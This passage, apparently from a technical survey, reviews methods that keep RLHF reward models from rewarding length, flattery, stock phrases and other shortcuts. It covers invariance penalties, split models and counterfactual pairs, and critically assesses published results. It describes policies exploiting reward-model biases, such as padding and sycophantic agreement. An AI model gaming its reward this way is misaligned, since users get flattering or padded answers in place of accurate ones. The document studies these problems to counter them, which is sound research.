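
$$r(X(a)) = r(X(a')) \quad \text{for all } a, a'$$

Wang and colleagues take this definition from Veitch and colleagues' 2021 work on text classification. The definition compares two versions of the same text, but ordinary preference data contain only one. We can still detect some violations in such data, because invariance has statistical consequences.

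An invariant score can use only the part of the text that the attribute does not affect, written $X^{\perp}$. Wherever $X^{\perp}$ is independent of the attribute, the score must be too. Veitch and colleagues prove what follows in three cases, with $L$ for the label:

| How the data arose | What an invariant score satisfies |
|---|---|
| The label helps to cause the text | $r \perp\!\!\!\perp A \mid L$ (independent given the label) |
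| The text helps to cause the label; attribute and label may have a common cause, but nobody selected the data on them | $r \perp\!\!\!\perp A$ (independent overall) |
| The text helps to cause the label; selection may link attribute and label, but they have no common cause, and the association is purely spurious | $r \perp\!\!\!\perp A \mid L$ (independent given the label) |

The second case fits much preference data, because annotators read a response before they judge it. Suppose that a user's belief affects both whether a response agrees with them and how they vote. The only path between the rest of the content and agreement is then $X^{\perp} \to L \leftarrow \text{belief} \to A$. Two arrows meet at the label, so this path carries no association unless the label is held fixed. Among the chosen responses alone, those that disagreed with the user will tend to have better content, since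 they were chosen without the help of agreement. An accurate reward model would score them higher, and a penalty applied within the chosen responses would discourage this. The same reasoning holds if annotators like agreement itself, which puts an arrow directly from $A$ to $L$.

The first case is like that of a film reviewer who decides on five stars and then writes the review. Praise and exclamation marks may go together across all reviews because both follow from the rating, yet be unrelated among five-star reviews. In the third case, someone has filtered the data jointly by label and attribute. Holding the label fixed blocks the association that the filter created, provided the association is purely spurious, meaning that given $X^{\perp}$ and $A$, the rest of the text carries no further information about the label.

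Length often falls outside all three cases because it can share a cause with quality. In the two-generator example, even a perfect reward model scores long answers 0.24 points higher on average. Among approved answers, long ones average 0.83 and short ones 0.65. Either penalty would therefore increase this model's training loss, even though the model is already invariant to length. Its scores are independent of length only within each generator, so a developer who has recorded the generator should apply the penalty separately within each one.

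Even the right independence condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance. A reward model that gives every response the same score satisfies every such condition. Comparing scores across prompts can also hide a dependence on length. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, another has answers of 300 and 400, and the reward model gives zero to the shorter answer and one to the longer. If "long" means more than 250 words, the long and short answers have the same scores, a zero and a one, although the longer answer wins every comparison. A penalty on the correlation between score and length would detect the problem at first, but the model could remove the correlation by adding half a point to both answers to the first prompt, which leaves the preference loss unchanged. Measuring both score and length relative to their averages for the same prompt prevents this.

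### Matching the scores of long and short responses

Wang and colleagues turn the independence condition into a penalty. For length, it works as follows.

1. Sort the responses into $M$ bins by length. They tried 10, 20 and 30 bins.
2. Collect the reward model's scores in each bin.
3. For each pair of bins, measure how far apart the two sets of scores are, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
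4. Add these distances to the usual preference loss, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$.

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big] + \lambda\sum_{m,m'}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\,P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$. The MMD searches a family of smooth functions for the one whose average differs most between two distributions, and squares the difference. In practice this needs only a kernel $k(s,t)$, a measure of similarity that is close to one when two scores are close together. With $s, s'$ drawn from one bin and $t, t'$ from the other,

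$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(t,t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s,t)]$$

The MMD is zero when the two bins have the same distribution of scores. Because it compares whole distributions, it can detect patterns that a correlation misses. For example, if long answers score 2 half the time and −2 the other half, while short answers always score zero, the averages are equal and the correlation is zero, but the MMD is positive.

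This is the unconditional version, which imposes independence over the whole dataset. The conditional version applies the penalty separately to the chosen and rejected responses, so it imposes independence given the label. With 30 bins and a batch of 128 pairs, this split reduces the average bin from about nine scores to about four, and a distance between two sets of four scores is very noisy.

In the length experiments, Wang and colleagues trained policies with many settings of each method. Both versions gave higher win rates than an ordinary reward model combined with a simple length penalty. Stronger regularisation made the reward model rank shorter responses higher. That reduces a preference for length, but the trend alone doesn't show how strong the regularisation should be.

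### A planted phrase and a planted concept

The sycophancy data allow a cleaner test of the theory. The researchers planted "Yes, you are right." in 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. A perfect reward model that scored correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0 would therefore average 0.8 on responses with the phrase and 0.2 on those without it. The unconditional penalty would punish the model for this gap. There is no gap within the chosen responses or within the rejected ones, so only the conditional penalty fits how the researchers built the data.

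They trained policies against each reward model, sampled 50 responses to every test prompt, and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. The share was 92.67% with the ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the unconditional version and 19.78% with the conditional one, which is the order the causal analysis predicts.

The size of the improvement is harder to judge. A policy that used the phrase in 97% of its responses, independently each time, would use it in all 50 responses for only about 22% of prompts. A result of 19.78% is therefore compatible with a policy that still opens nearly every response with it.

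The experiment is also weak evidence about harmful sycophancy, because the user's tentative answer is always correct. It tests whether a reward model relies on a stock phrase, so a model could pass and still favour a response that agrees with a user who wrongly thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Wang and colleagues also introduced a correlation between sentiment and subject matter. Among Yelp reviews, for example, they kept positive ones only if they were linked to food. They then trained reward models and policies to classify reviews as positive or negative. They measured bias as how far the presence of a concept shifts the policy towards one answer, with zero being ideal. The figures below are averages of the absolute bias over the three concepts in each dataset.

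| | Ordinary | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp: accuracy when the concept is present | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Yelp: bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| Amazon shoes: accuracy when the concept is present | 67.0% | 65.3% | 82.4% |
| Amazon shoes: bias | 9.9 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| IMDB films: accuracy when the concept is present | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| IMDB films: bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |

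Because the researchers selected reviews by sentiment and concept together, the theory again favours the conditional version. It did best on Yelp and Amazon. On IMDB it had the lowest bias, but its accuracy was 16 points lower than the ordinary model's, and a policy that guesses at random also has little bias. The conditional penalty may have been too strong on IMDB, where it was set to 0.3, compared with 0.1 on the other two datasets.

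Neither version is a safe default. In a further experiment on demographic discrimination, with 60 groups defined by age, gender and race, the unconditional version had the lowest average discrimination score, at 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional version and 0.121 for the ordinary reward model.

### Giving the shortcut its own part of the model

Another family of methods lets the model learn the shortcut, but in a separate component that the developer can discard. Shen and colleagues did this for length in 2023 with a product of experts. They trained a main reward model alongside a small one meant to capture length, and disturbed the small model's input so that it would learn little about content. Multiplying the two models' preference probabilities and renormalising is equivalent to adding their score differences $a$ and $b$:

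$$\frac{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)}{\sigma(a)\,\sigma(b)+\sigma(-a)\,\sigma(-b)} = \sigma(a+b)$$

During training, the small model can therefore account for wins that length predicts, which leaves less training signal for the main model to learn them. After training, only the main model scores responses.

ODIN, from 2024, does much the same within one network. Two linear heads read the same internal representation, and the sum of their outputs predicts the preference. Training pushes one head's output to correlate with length and the other's not to, and reinforcement learning uses only the second head. Because detail and length usually rise together, the length component in both methods can include reward for detail, which is lost when the developer discards that component. Bu and colleagues found that ODIN predicted human choices less well than an ordinary reward model, which is consistent with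 this explanation.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes CausalRM, which aims to separate shortcuts without the developer naming them. The model's embedding $h$ of a prompt and response feeds two smaller representations, a "causal" one, $z^{c}$, with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" one, $z^{nc}$, with 512. The reward is a linear function of $z^{c}$ alone. Three further components shape the split:

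- A decoder has to rebuild $h$ from the two representations together, which discourages the model from simply dropping information.
- An adversary tries to predict the preferred response from $z^{nc}$. Gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the encoder, trains the encoder to make this prediction fail.
- KL penalties limit how much information each representation holds.

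The encoder minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda^{c}_{\text{KL}}\mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda^{nc}_{\text{KL}}\mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_{\text{adv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual preference loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ the reconstruction error and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ the adversary's loss, which the adversary itself tries to reduce.

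The results are good. On mathematics, CausalRM ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly, against 67.9% for a standard reward model. Policies trained with it solved 74.0% of the problems, against 67.8% with the standard model. The researchers also compared its ranking accuracy with that of two methods that target length explicitly:

| | Accuracy, familiar datasets | Accuracy, new datasets | Variation of reward with length |
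|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 68.8% | 83.2% | 0.12 |
| MMD penalty | 69.3% | 83.6% | 0.09 |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 0.03 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the average reward across length groups. In a second test, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected dialogue responses. On test data where the phrase no longer predicted the better response, the standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7.

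It is not obvious why this works, because nothing in the objective identifies length or a stock phrase as spurious. If length helps to predict the labels, the adversary can use it, so the encoder learns to keep length out of $z^{nc}$. The decoder still needs length to rebuild $h$, which pushes length into $z^{c}$, the part that determines the reward. By this reasoning, the adversary could make the reward depend more on a predictive shortcut.

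The paper proves that the true causal factor is recoverable up to an invertible transformation. The proof assumes that the spurious features vary across several environments while the distribution of the learned representation stays the same. Training uses one preference dataset and has no term that compares environments, so the theorem does not explain the results. The limits that the KL penalties place on information are a more plausible explanation. Removing both penalties lowered accuracy on new mathematics datasets by 11.0 points, while removing the adversary lowered it by 4.1. A narrow $z^{c}$ has to favour the strongest predictors of preference. In these datasets that may have been the content, but where a shortcut predicts the labels better, the same pressure could favour the shortcut.

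### Rewarding attention to the prompt

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to strengthen the influence of the prompt's intent instead of weakening particular attributes. Their method, CARP, assumes that a response which addresses its prompt contains enough information to recover it. They train a decoder to predict an embedding $e(x)$ of the prompt from features $u(y)$ of the response, and use its error as a score:

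$$s(x,y) = \big\|\hat{L}\,u(y) + \hat{b} - e(x)\big\|^2$$

The decoder learns from four responses to each prompt, three of them by different language models. Whatever the four have in common probably reflects the prompt, while one writer's wordiness or flattery should average out. The error then enters the preference loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)]\big)$$

If the preferred response strays further from the prompt than the rejected one, the added term is positive and the model learns less from the comparison. In theory, the fitted reward equals the ordinary reward minus $k\,s(x,y)$.

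To test the decoder, Lu and colleagues used a language model to make 300 responses longer or more sycophantic. The decoder's error was lower for the original than for the altered version in 87.7% of cases, compared with 79.3% when the decoder was trained on one response per prompt. The error distinguished chosen from rejected responses no better than chance, so it measures something other than overall quality.

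With a 9-billion-parameter model, CARP raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%, while RRM, the method that borrows responses from other prompts, reached 85.9%. With a 2-billion-parameter model, CARP reached 74.5% and RRM 75.5%. Lu and colleagues also tested the models on pairs of lengthened and shortened versions of the same text. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model scored one kind higher about three quarters of the time, and the CARP model did so about half the time.

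Agreement is harder for this method to handle because its theory assumes that artifacts are independent of the prompt, and whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user said. A response that confirms Sydney as Australia's capital repeats part of the prompt, which may make the prompt easier to reconstruct. Safety is a related problem because a good refusal departs from what the prompt asked for. Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term in extreme cases, but accuracy on safety still fell from 83.2% to 79.1% with the smaller model.

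### Several shortcuts in one penalty

A developer who does know which attributes to suppress can treat them together. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a method called PRISM that first measures each attribute $\Phi_j$ of a response. A program counts characters and the variety of words, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. The loss is

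$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-\lambda_1 K(y_w,y_l)\big) + \lambda_2\sum_j \rho(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

$$K(y_w,y_l) = \sum_j \alpha_j \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\Phi_j(y_w)-\Phi_j(y_l)\|^2}{\omega_j^2}\Big)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch, the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one, and $\omega_j$ sets how quickly similarity fades. $K$ is close to one when two responses have similar attributes. Subtracting it makes the model seek a larger lead on pairs whose result the attributes cannot explain. The effect is slight, because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. For two responses with equal scores, that raises the size of the update by at most 5%. The correlation penalty probably does more of the work.

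PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for the next best method in the comparison. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong responses, its rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. Yet its accuracy was 90.6% on the easy pairs, where the better response has the more elaborate style, and 46.9% on the hard pairs, where the worse response does. Guessing would give 50%. PRISM's rewards therefore responded strongly to style within pairs despite the near-zero correlation across the dataset, much as in the example with two prompts.

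The attributes also have to be chosen carefully. Ye and colleagues have GPT-4o rate creativity and helpfulness as well as sycophancy, but penalising the correlation between reward and helpfulness would suppress what the reward model is supposed to measure.

### Invariance across datasets

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which dates from 2019, replaces the list of attributes with a set of environments, such as datasets collected in different ways. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ on which one predictor $w$ is the best choice in every environment at once:

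$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{w'} R_e(w'\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R_e$ is the preference loss in environment $e$. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 80% in another. If the reward model scores responses by length alone, the bonus for the longer response that best fits the first dataset is $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points, and the best fit for the second is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ points. No single bonus is best in both, so IRM rejects length as a feature.

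IRM removes a shortcut only if the shortcut's correlation with the preference labels varies between environments. If the longer response wins 70% of the time in both datasets, giving it a bonus of 0.85 is best in each, and IRM keeps the bonus. This happens when annotators like long answers everywhere. Even if the correlation varies, IRM can fail when there are no more environments than independent spurious features, and this is true even of linear models. Large networks pose a further problem. The practical version of IRM penalises the slope of each environment's loss, but a network that fits all its training pairs almost perfectly has a slope near zero in every environment, whatever features it uses.

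Preference data can also make IRM reject quality. Suppose careful annotators pick the better response 90% of the time and hasty ones 70%. The best bonus for quality is then 2.20 points in the careful group and 0.85 in the hasty group, so quality fails the same test that length failed. To avoid this, the developer would have to let the scale of the scores differ between groups, or choose environments whose annotators are equally reliable.

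IRM has had little influence on reward modelling so far. Ye and colleagues cite it as a precedent but argue that preference data rarely come with the annotations such methods need. CausalRM's theorem relies on environments, but its training does not use them. Developers could get environments with little effort by recording the source of each pair, and they could also use those records to apply the within-generator penalty.

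### Choosing the attribute, the penalty and its strength

Full invariance is a sensible target for attributes that a good judge would never use, such as triple spacing or a stock opening phrase, but a poor one for length when prompts need detail. In that case, a developer can penalise the reward model only for letting length affect the reward among responses with similar content, or train it on pairs that differ only in padding.

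The right penalty depends on why the attribute correlates with the label. If annotators' tastes or users' beliefs link the two, the scores should be independent of the attribute over the whole dataset. If someone placed or filtered the attribute according to the label, the scores should be independent of it among chosen responses and among rejected responses separately. If the attribute shares a cause with quality, the scores should be independent of it within each level of that cause. When several of these explanations apply, every simple independence condition may be wrong, and edited pairs are safer. A correlation penalty is enough for a roughly linear relation and works with small batches. The MMD also detects nonlinear relations and differences in spread, but needs more responses per bin.

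Values for the strength do not transfer between methods, or even between datasets. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 100 for length, while Lu and colleagues used a $k$ of 64,000 for their larger model. A developer should train several versions, run the double-rewrite audit on each, and choose the one where the edit's effect on the reward is closest to its effect on people, which need not be zero. The correlation inside the penalty can't be used to make this choice, because training reduces it directly.

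An over-corrected model may reverse its preference, for instance by favouring answers too short to be complete when it used to favour padding. Its accuracy may also drift towards chance, as on IMDB. A small loss of accuracy is ambiguous, because a model that stops copying a bias in the labels will also predict those labels less well. Pairs with known answers avoid this ambiguity. The CausalRM researchers took correct mathematical solutions and changed only the final answer, making it wrong. CausalRM lowered its score in 86.1% of cases and the standard reward model in 65.0%. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the whole embedding into one narrow representation, did so in only 29.1%, so it had become insensitive to whether the final answer was correct.

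## Training on counterfactual response pairs

Penalties depend on the correlations a dataset happens to contain, but a developer can instead use counterfactual data augmentation, which adds pairs that differ in only one chosen attribute. The two responses should tie if the attribute is unwanted, such as padding, and the better version should win if it is wanted, such as correctness.

The developer labels the edited pairs by rule instead of asking an annotator, so the pairs can counter label bias, which backdoor adjustment does not remove. They can also supply combinations of attributes that the original data lack. However, the developer has to know which attributes are unwanted and be able to change one without altering the response's other attributes.

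### One prompt and its pairs

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and the right answer is six minutes, not twelve. The dataset has one pair for this prompt, in which a padded correct answer was preferred to a short wrong one. Removing the padding from the correct answer and adding padding to the wrong one creates two more responses, and the four responses form six pairs. In the table, $q$ is the number of points a reward model gives for correctness, and $\ell$ is the number it gives for padding.

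| Pair | Label | Lead of the first response |
|---|---|---|
| Padded correct, short wrong (original) | First wins | $q + \ell$ |
| Short correct, short wrong | First wins | $q$ |
| Padded correct, padded wrong | First wins | $q$ |
| Short correct, padded wrong | First wins | $q - \ell$ |
| Padded correct, short correct | Tie | $\ell$ |
| Padded wrong, short wrong | Tie | $\ell$ |

The original pair constrains only the sum $q + \ell$. A model with $q = 0.5$ and $\ell = 1.5$ fits it well, but scores the padded wrong answer one point above the short correct one. For a tie, the usual loss is

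$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when $\Delta$ is zero.

The ties matter because the other four pairs, which also push $\ell$ towards 0, have little influence on it once a model distinguishes correct from incorrect responses well. At $q = 4$ and $\ell = 1$, the model orders all four correctly, and the two ties push $\ell$ down about eleven times as hard as those pairs combined. Without ties, a reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give a one-point bonus for padding, which a policy would exploit.

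An answer that adds "then put the egg in cold water to stop it cooking" is longer because it includes a useful step. A developer should ask people to judge such an answer before labelling the pair a tie.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

Some reward models barely use the prompt. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models on human rankings from the OpenAssistant dataset, then replaced the test prompts with an empty prompt or with prompts from other examples. The model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the preferred response 57.9% of the time with the real prompt, 58.2% with the empty one and 56.3% with a random one. All six models made the same choice with and without the real prompt in more than 85% of cases. Always choosing the longer response would have been about as accurate,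 since it was the preferred one in 59.8% of the test pairs.

RRM addresses this problem without editing any text. For each original pair, Liu and colleagues borrow four responses from two other prompts and form 14 new comparisons. In eight of them, they pair a response written for the prompt with a borrowed one and label the first as the winner, even if it lost the original comparison. In the other six, they pair two borrowed responses and label them a tie.

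Their justification uses the graph described earlier, with its contextual signal $S$, context-free artifact $A$ and label $C$. If $A$ does not affect $C$, two independence conditions follow for responses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$:

$$A \perp\!\!\!\perp C \mid (Y_1, Y_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \perp\!\!\!\perp C \mid S$$

Some of the added pairs keep the same two responses but change the prompt, so the label changes while the artifacts stay the same. Others keep a relevant winner and change the borrowed loser, which changes the artifacts but not the label. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on the enlarged dataset removes the arrow from $A$ to $C$.

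That conclusion is too strong. Fixing two responses also fixes their lengths, so the left-hand condition holds for length even if annotators strongly prefer long answers. The original pairs keep their labels, including any bias in them. A reward model could fit all the data by ignoring length when a response is off-topic and rewarding length when both responses are relevant.

Liu and colleagues' filtering of the data may explain more of the effect. They scored a random half of the new comparisons with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. A model that favours length will make many of its mistakes where the borrowed response is longer, so the filter tends to keep pairs in which the shorter response is preferred. About 60% of the preferred responses in the original data were the longer ones, but in the enlarged data preferred responses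 were shorter on average than rejected ones.

The added pairs enlarged the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. With Gemma-2-9b-it as the base model, average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat prompts, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. Accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts affect mathematics and code less, which would explain why accuracy there did not improve but not why it fell.

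They also tested policies on AlpacaEval-2, which compares responses with those of GPT-4 and reports both a raw and a length-corrected win rate. Some policies used best-of-64 selection. Others used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a reinforcement learning stage. Each pair consisted of the responses that the reward model ranked best and worst out of five.

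| Policy and reward model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, ordinary | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64, RRM | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO, ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO, ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| DPO, RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

The DPO policy's length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points, but its plain win rate rose by only two, so much of the improvement came from shorter answers of similar appeal. Leaving out the ties between borrowed responses lowered the length-controlled rate by less than a point.

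The rule that a borrowed response always loses is sometimes wrong. A polite refusal written for one dangerous request suits many others, but under the rule it loses to a harmful answer written for the prompt. RRM also provides little training signal about agreement, because a response that confirms a user's mistake is on-topic and so beats every borrowed response.

### Changing the request instead of the response

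Cai and colleagues keep the response and edit the prompt. If the preferred response has 80 words, they might add "in 50 words or less" to the prompt, so that the response breaks the instruction. Its score should then be higher with the plain prompt $x$ than with the edited prompt $x_1$. For the rejected response they add an instruction that it satisfies, giving a prompt $x_2$, and label the response as better with the instruction than without it. The loss for these comparisons is

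$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_1,y_w)\big)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Training combines them with the original pairs, which by Cai and colleagues' account roughly doubles the number of pairs.

In an ordinary pair, both responses share a prompt, so the arbitrary prompt-only shift $b(x)$ cancels. It doesn't cancel when the prompts differ, as they do here, and the model can use it as a shortcut. If the new data covered only preferred responses, the prompt with a length instruction would be on the losing side of every pair, and the model could fit the labels by lowering its scores for all such prompts. When Cai and colleagues trained on that half alone, the models gave a response a lower score under a length instruction even when the response complied.

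Using both halves removes that shortcut but leaves another, because preferred responses always break the length instruction and rejected ones always satisfy it. A model that recognises quality could therefore fit the labels without using length. Adding preferred responses that satisfy the instruction and rejected ones that break it would prevent this. The label for rejected responses is also a convention, since nobody was asked whether an answer suits a 100-word request better than one with no length instruction.

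A simpler design, which added length instructions to ordinary pairs, did worse. Models trained on these pairs quickly learned to follow the instructions but became less accurate at judging quality.

To measure quality separately from length, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with a longer rejected response and once with a shorter one. Their reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 73.1% accuracy on this set, compared with 59.3% for an ordinary reward model and 67.6% for ODIN. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the accuracies were 72.4%, 55.6% and 60.9%. Removing either half of the new comparisons from training lowered accuracy to roughly that of the ordinary model.

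They also trained a small policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning with the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reward models. The policy won 40.3% of comparisons against the instruct model it started from when trained with the ordinary reward, 45.0% with ODIN and 49.3% with the new reward. Its responses were less than half as long with the new reward as with the ordinary one. The correction avoided most of the harm from the ordinary reward, but a win rate of 49.3% is little evidence that training improved the policy.

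### Adding the unwanted attribute to the loser

Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited pairs to repair the four reward models they had audited. They looked for training pairs in which neither response showed a given attribute and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They kept the original chosen response as the preferred one in each edited pair. They mixed in examples from Chatbot Arena to limit the change in the data, then trained the reward models further on the combined set.

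Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, and accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection. The audit had found no excess preference for either attribute. The pairs' design makes overcorrection likely. In the egg example, a short correct answer is paired with a padded wrong one, and the correct answer leads by $q - \ell$. Making $\ell$ negative increases this lead just as well as raising $q$ does, and there are no ties to keep $\ell$ at zero. A developer should therefore edit only attributes that the reward model favours more than people do, and include ties if the aim is indifference.

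The researchers did not train a policy with the corrected models, and they acknowledge that RewardBench is a coarse measure of usefulness.

### Varying length and content separately

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes a four-stage procedure that edits length and content one at a time.

1. From about 699,000 preference pairs, they select those in which the preferred response is clearly longer and sample 50,000.
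2. GPT-4o-mini writes two kinds of variants. One kind keeps the meaning and changes the length, for example by adding or removing filler. The other keeps the length and changes the content, for example by removing details or substituting information. This gives about 945,000 edited comparisons.
3. A reference reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B scores the original pairs and the variants. If changing only the length reverses its choice in more than half of the comparisons for a pair, the researchers class that pair as length-biased. They found 23,651 such pairs, or 47%.
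4. For a biased pair in which the model chose the longer response $A$ over $B$, they shorten $A$ to the length of $B$ and label $B$ the winner. They also train the reward model to prefer $A$ to a version of equal length with worse content.

The final dataset has 412,286 comparisons. Its weakness is that a 3-billion-parameter reward model can overturn the original label, which favoured the longer response in every sampled pair. If shortening $A$ removed a useful fact, the model may correctly score $B$ higher than the shortened version, but the new label implies that the full version of $A$ was also worse. Any other shortcut that model relies on also affects the new labels.

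The corrected reward models lost most of their preference for length, but the benchmarks provide little evidence that they score responses by quality instead. On Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred a much shorter response, full retraining raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the original RewardBench, the same model scored between 49% and 53% in every category, and its accuracy on chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. Retraining only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, left accuracy on the Arena pairs at 24.8%.

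The policies did better than those figures suggest. Kim and colleagues trained a policy based on OpenLLaMA-3B with reinforcement learning and compared its answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat. With the corrected reward, it won 32.6% of comparisons, up from 28.5% with the uncorrected reward, although its answers were about half as long. The length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. ODIN produced equally short answers but won only 11.3%. Training on the pairs with degraded content may have helped the reward model distinguish between this policy's outputs in ways that RewardBench does not measure.

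### Upgrading and degrading named attributes

Crome, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uses the most heavily edited data. It is designed for cases where the developer does not know which shortcuts a reward model will learn. Its causal graph assumes that true quality depends only on the prompt and a few causal attributes of the answer, such as factuality and relevance. It treats all other attributes as spurious, and the developer does not have to list them.

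Gemini 2.0 Flash names five causal attributes, then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. An upgraded answer should beat the original, and the original should beat a degraded one. For the neutral pairs, Srivastava and colleagues attach two answers to an unrelated prompt and label them a tie, as RRM does with borrowed responses. The loss adds the two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{original, causal}}\log\sigma(\Delta_{wl}) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{neutral}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta_{12})+\log\sigma(-\Delta_{12})\big]$$

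Here $\Delta_{wl}$ is the winner's lead, $\Delta_{12}$ is the difference between two tied answers, and $\lambda$ is 1 in the experiments. The researchers start from about 60,000 pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset and keep the edited pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. The final dataset is about 3.5 times the original size.

They tested three base models. The table gives accuracy for the largest, Gemma-2-9B-IT, trained to compare two answers directly. reWordBench is a version of RewardBench with altered text, such as paraphrases, typing errors and irrelevant comments.

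| | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |

All three models do about equally well on held-out pairs from the training source, so an ordinary validation set would not have shown the improvement. RRM lowered safety accuracy in this comparison, although it had raised safety accuracy in Liu and colleagues' test. With Bradley–Terry reward models, Crome still had the highest average, at 85.5% against 83.5% for RRM, but RRM did better on difficult chat prompts.

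The tests on policies used only best-of-$N$ selection. With 32 responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the response chosen by Crome in 44.8% of cases and the one chosen by the ordinary reward model in 21.9%; the rest were ties. On harmful requests, Crome slowed but did not stop the rise in harmful responses as $N$ increased. Between $N = 2$ and $N = 32$, the share of these requests that drew a harmful response grew from 32.8% to 42.1% under the ordinary reward model and from 32.2% to 39.4% under Crome.

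To support the design, Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes, so even a large number of unknown spurious attributes adds little error. One condition is that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one. They acknowledge that it sometimes does, for instance when a clearer answer is also longer. They rely on the neutral pairs to remove the resulting bias, and adding neutral pairs of any kind did improve on training with causal pairs alone. But the theorem cannot explain this improvement, because rewarding two answers equally under an unrelated prompt does not require rewarding them equally when both are relevant.

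### What the edits miss or add

If a side effect of an edit always appears in the preferred response, or always in the rejected one, it becomes a new shortcut. Suppose that 80% of the edits that improve clarity also lengthen the answer. The longer answer is then the preferred one in 80% of those pairs, which is a stronger correlation between length and preference than in most preference data.

The rewriter's own style can have the same effect. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' new pairs, GPT-4o wrote every rejected response and none of the preferred ones, so a reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's phrasing. Their test would not reveal this, because they used double rewriting, so GPT-4o had rewritten both versions in each test pair. Crome is less prone to this problem because its rewritten answers include both improved versions, which are preferred, and degraded versions, which are rejected.

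Filters offer limited protection against faulty edits. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that each edit had preserved the intended factor, and it rejected about 1% of the content edits and fewer of the length edits. Either GPT-4o-mini almost never made a mistake when editing, or the classifier missed most of its mistakes.

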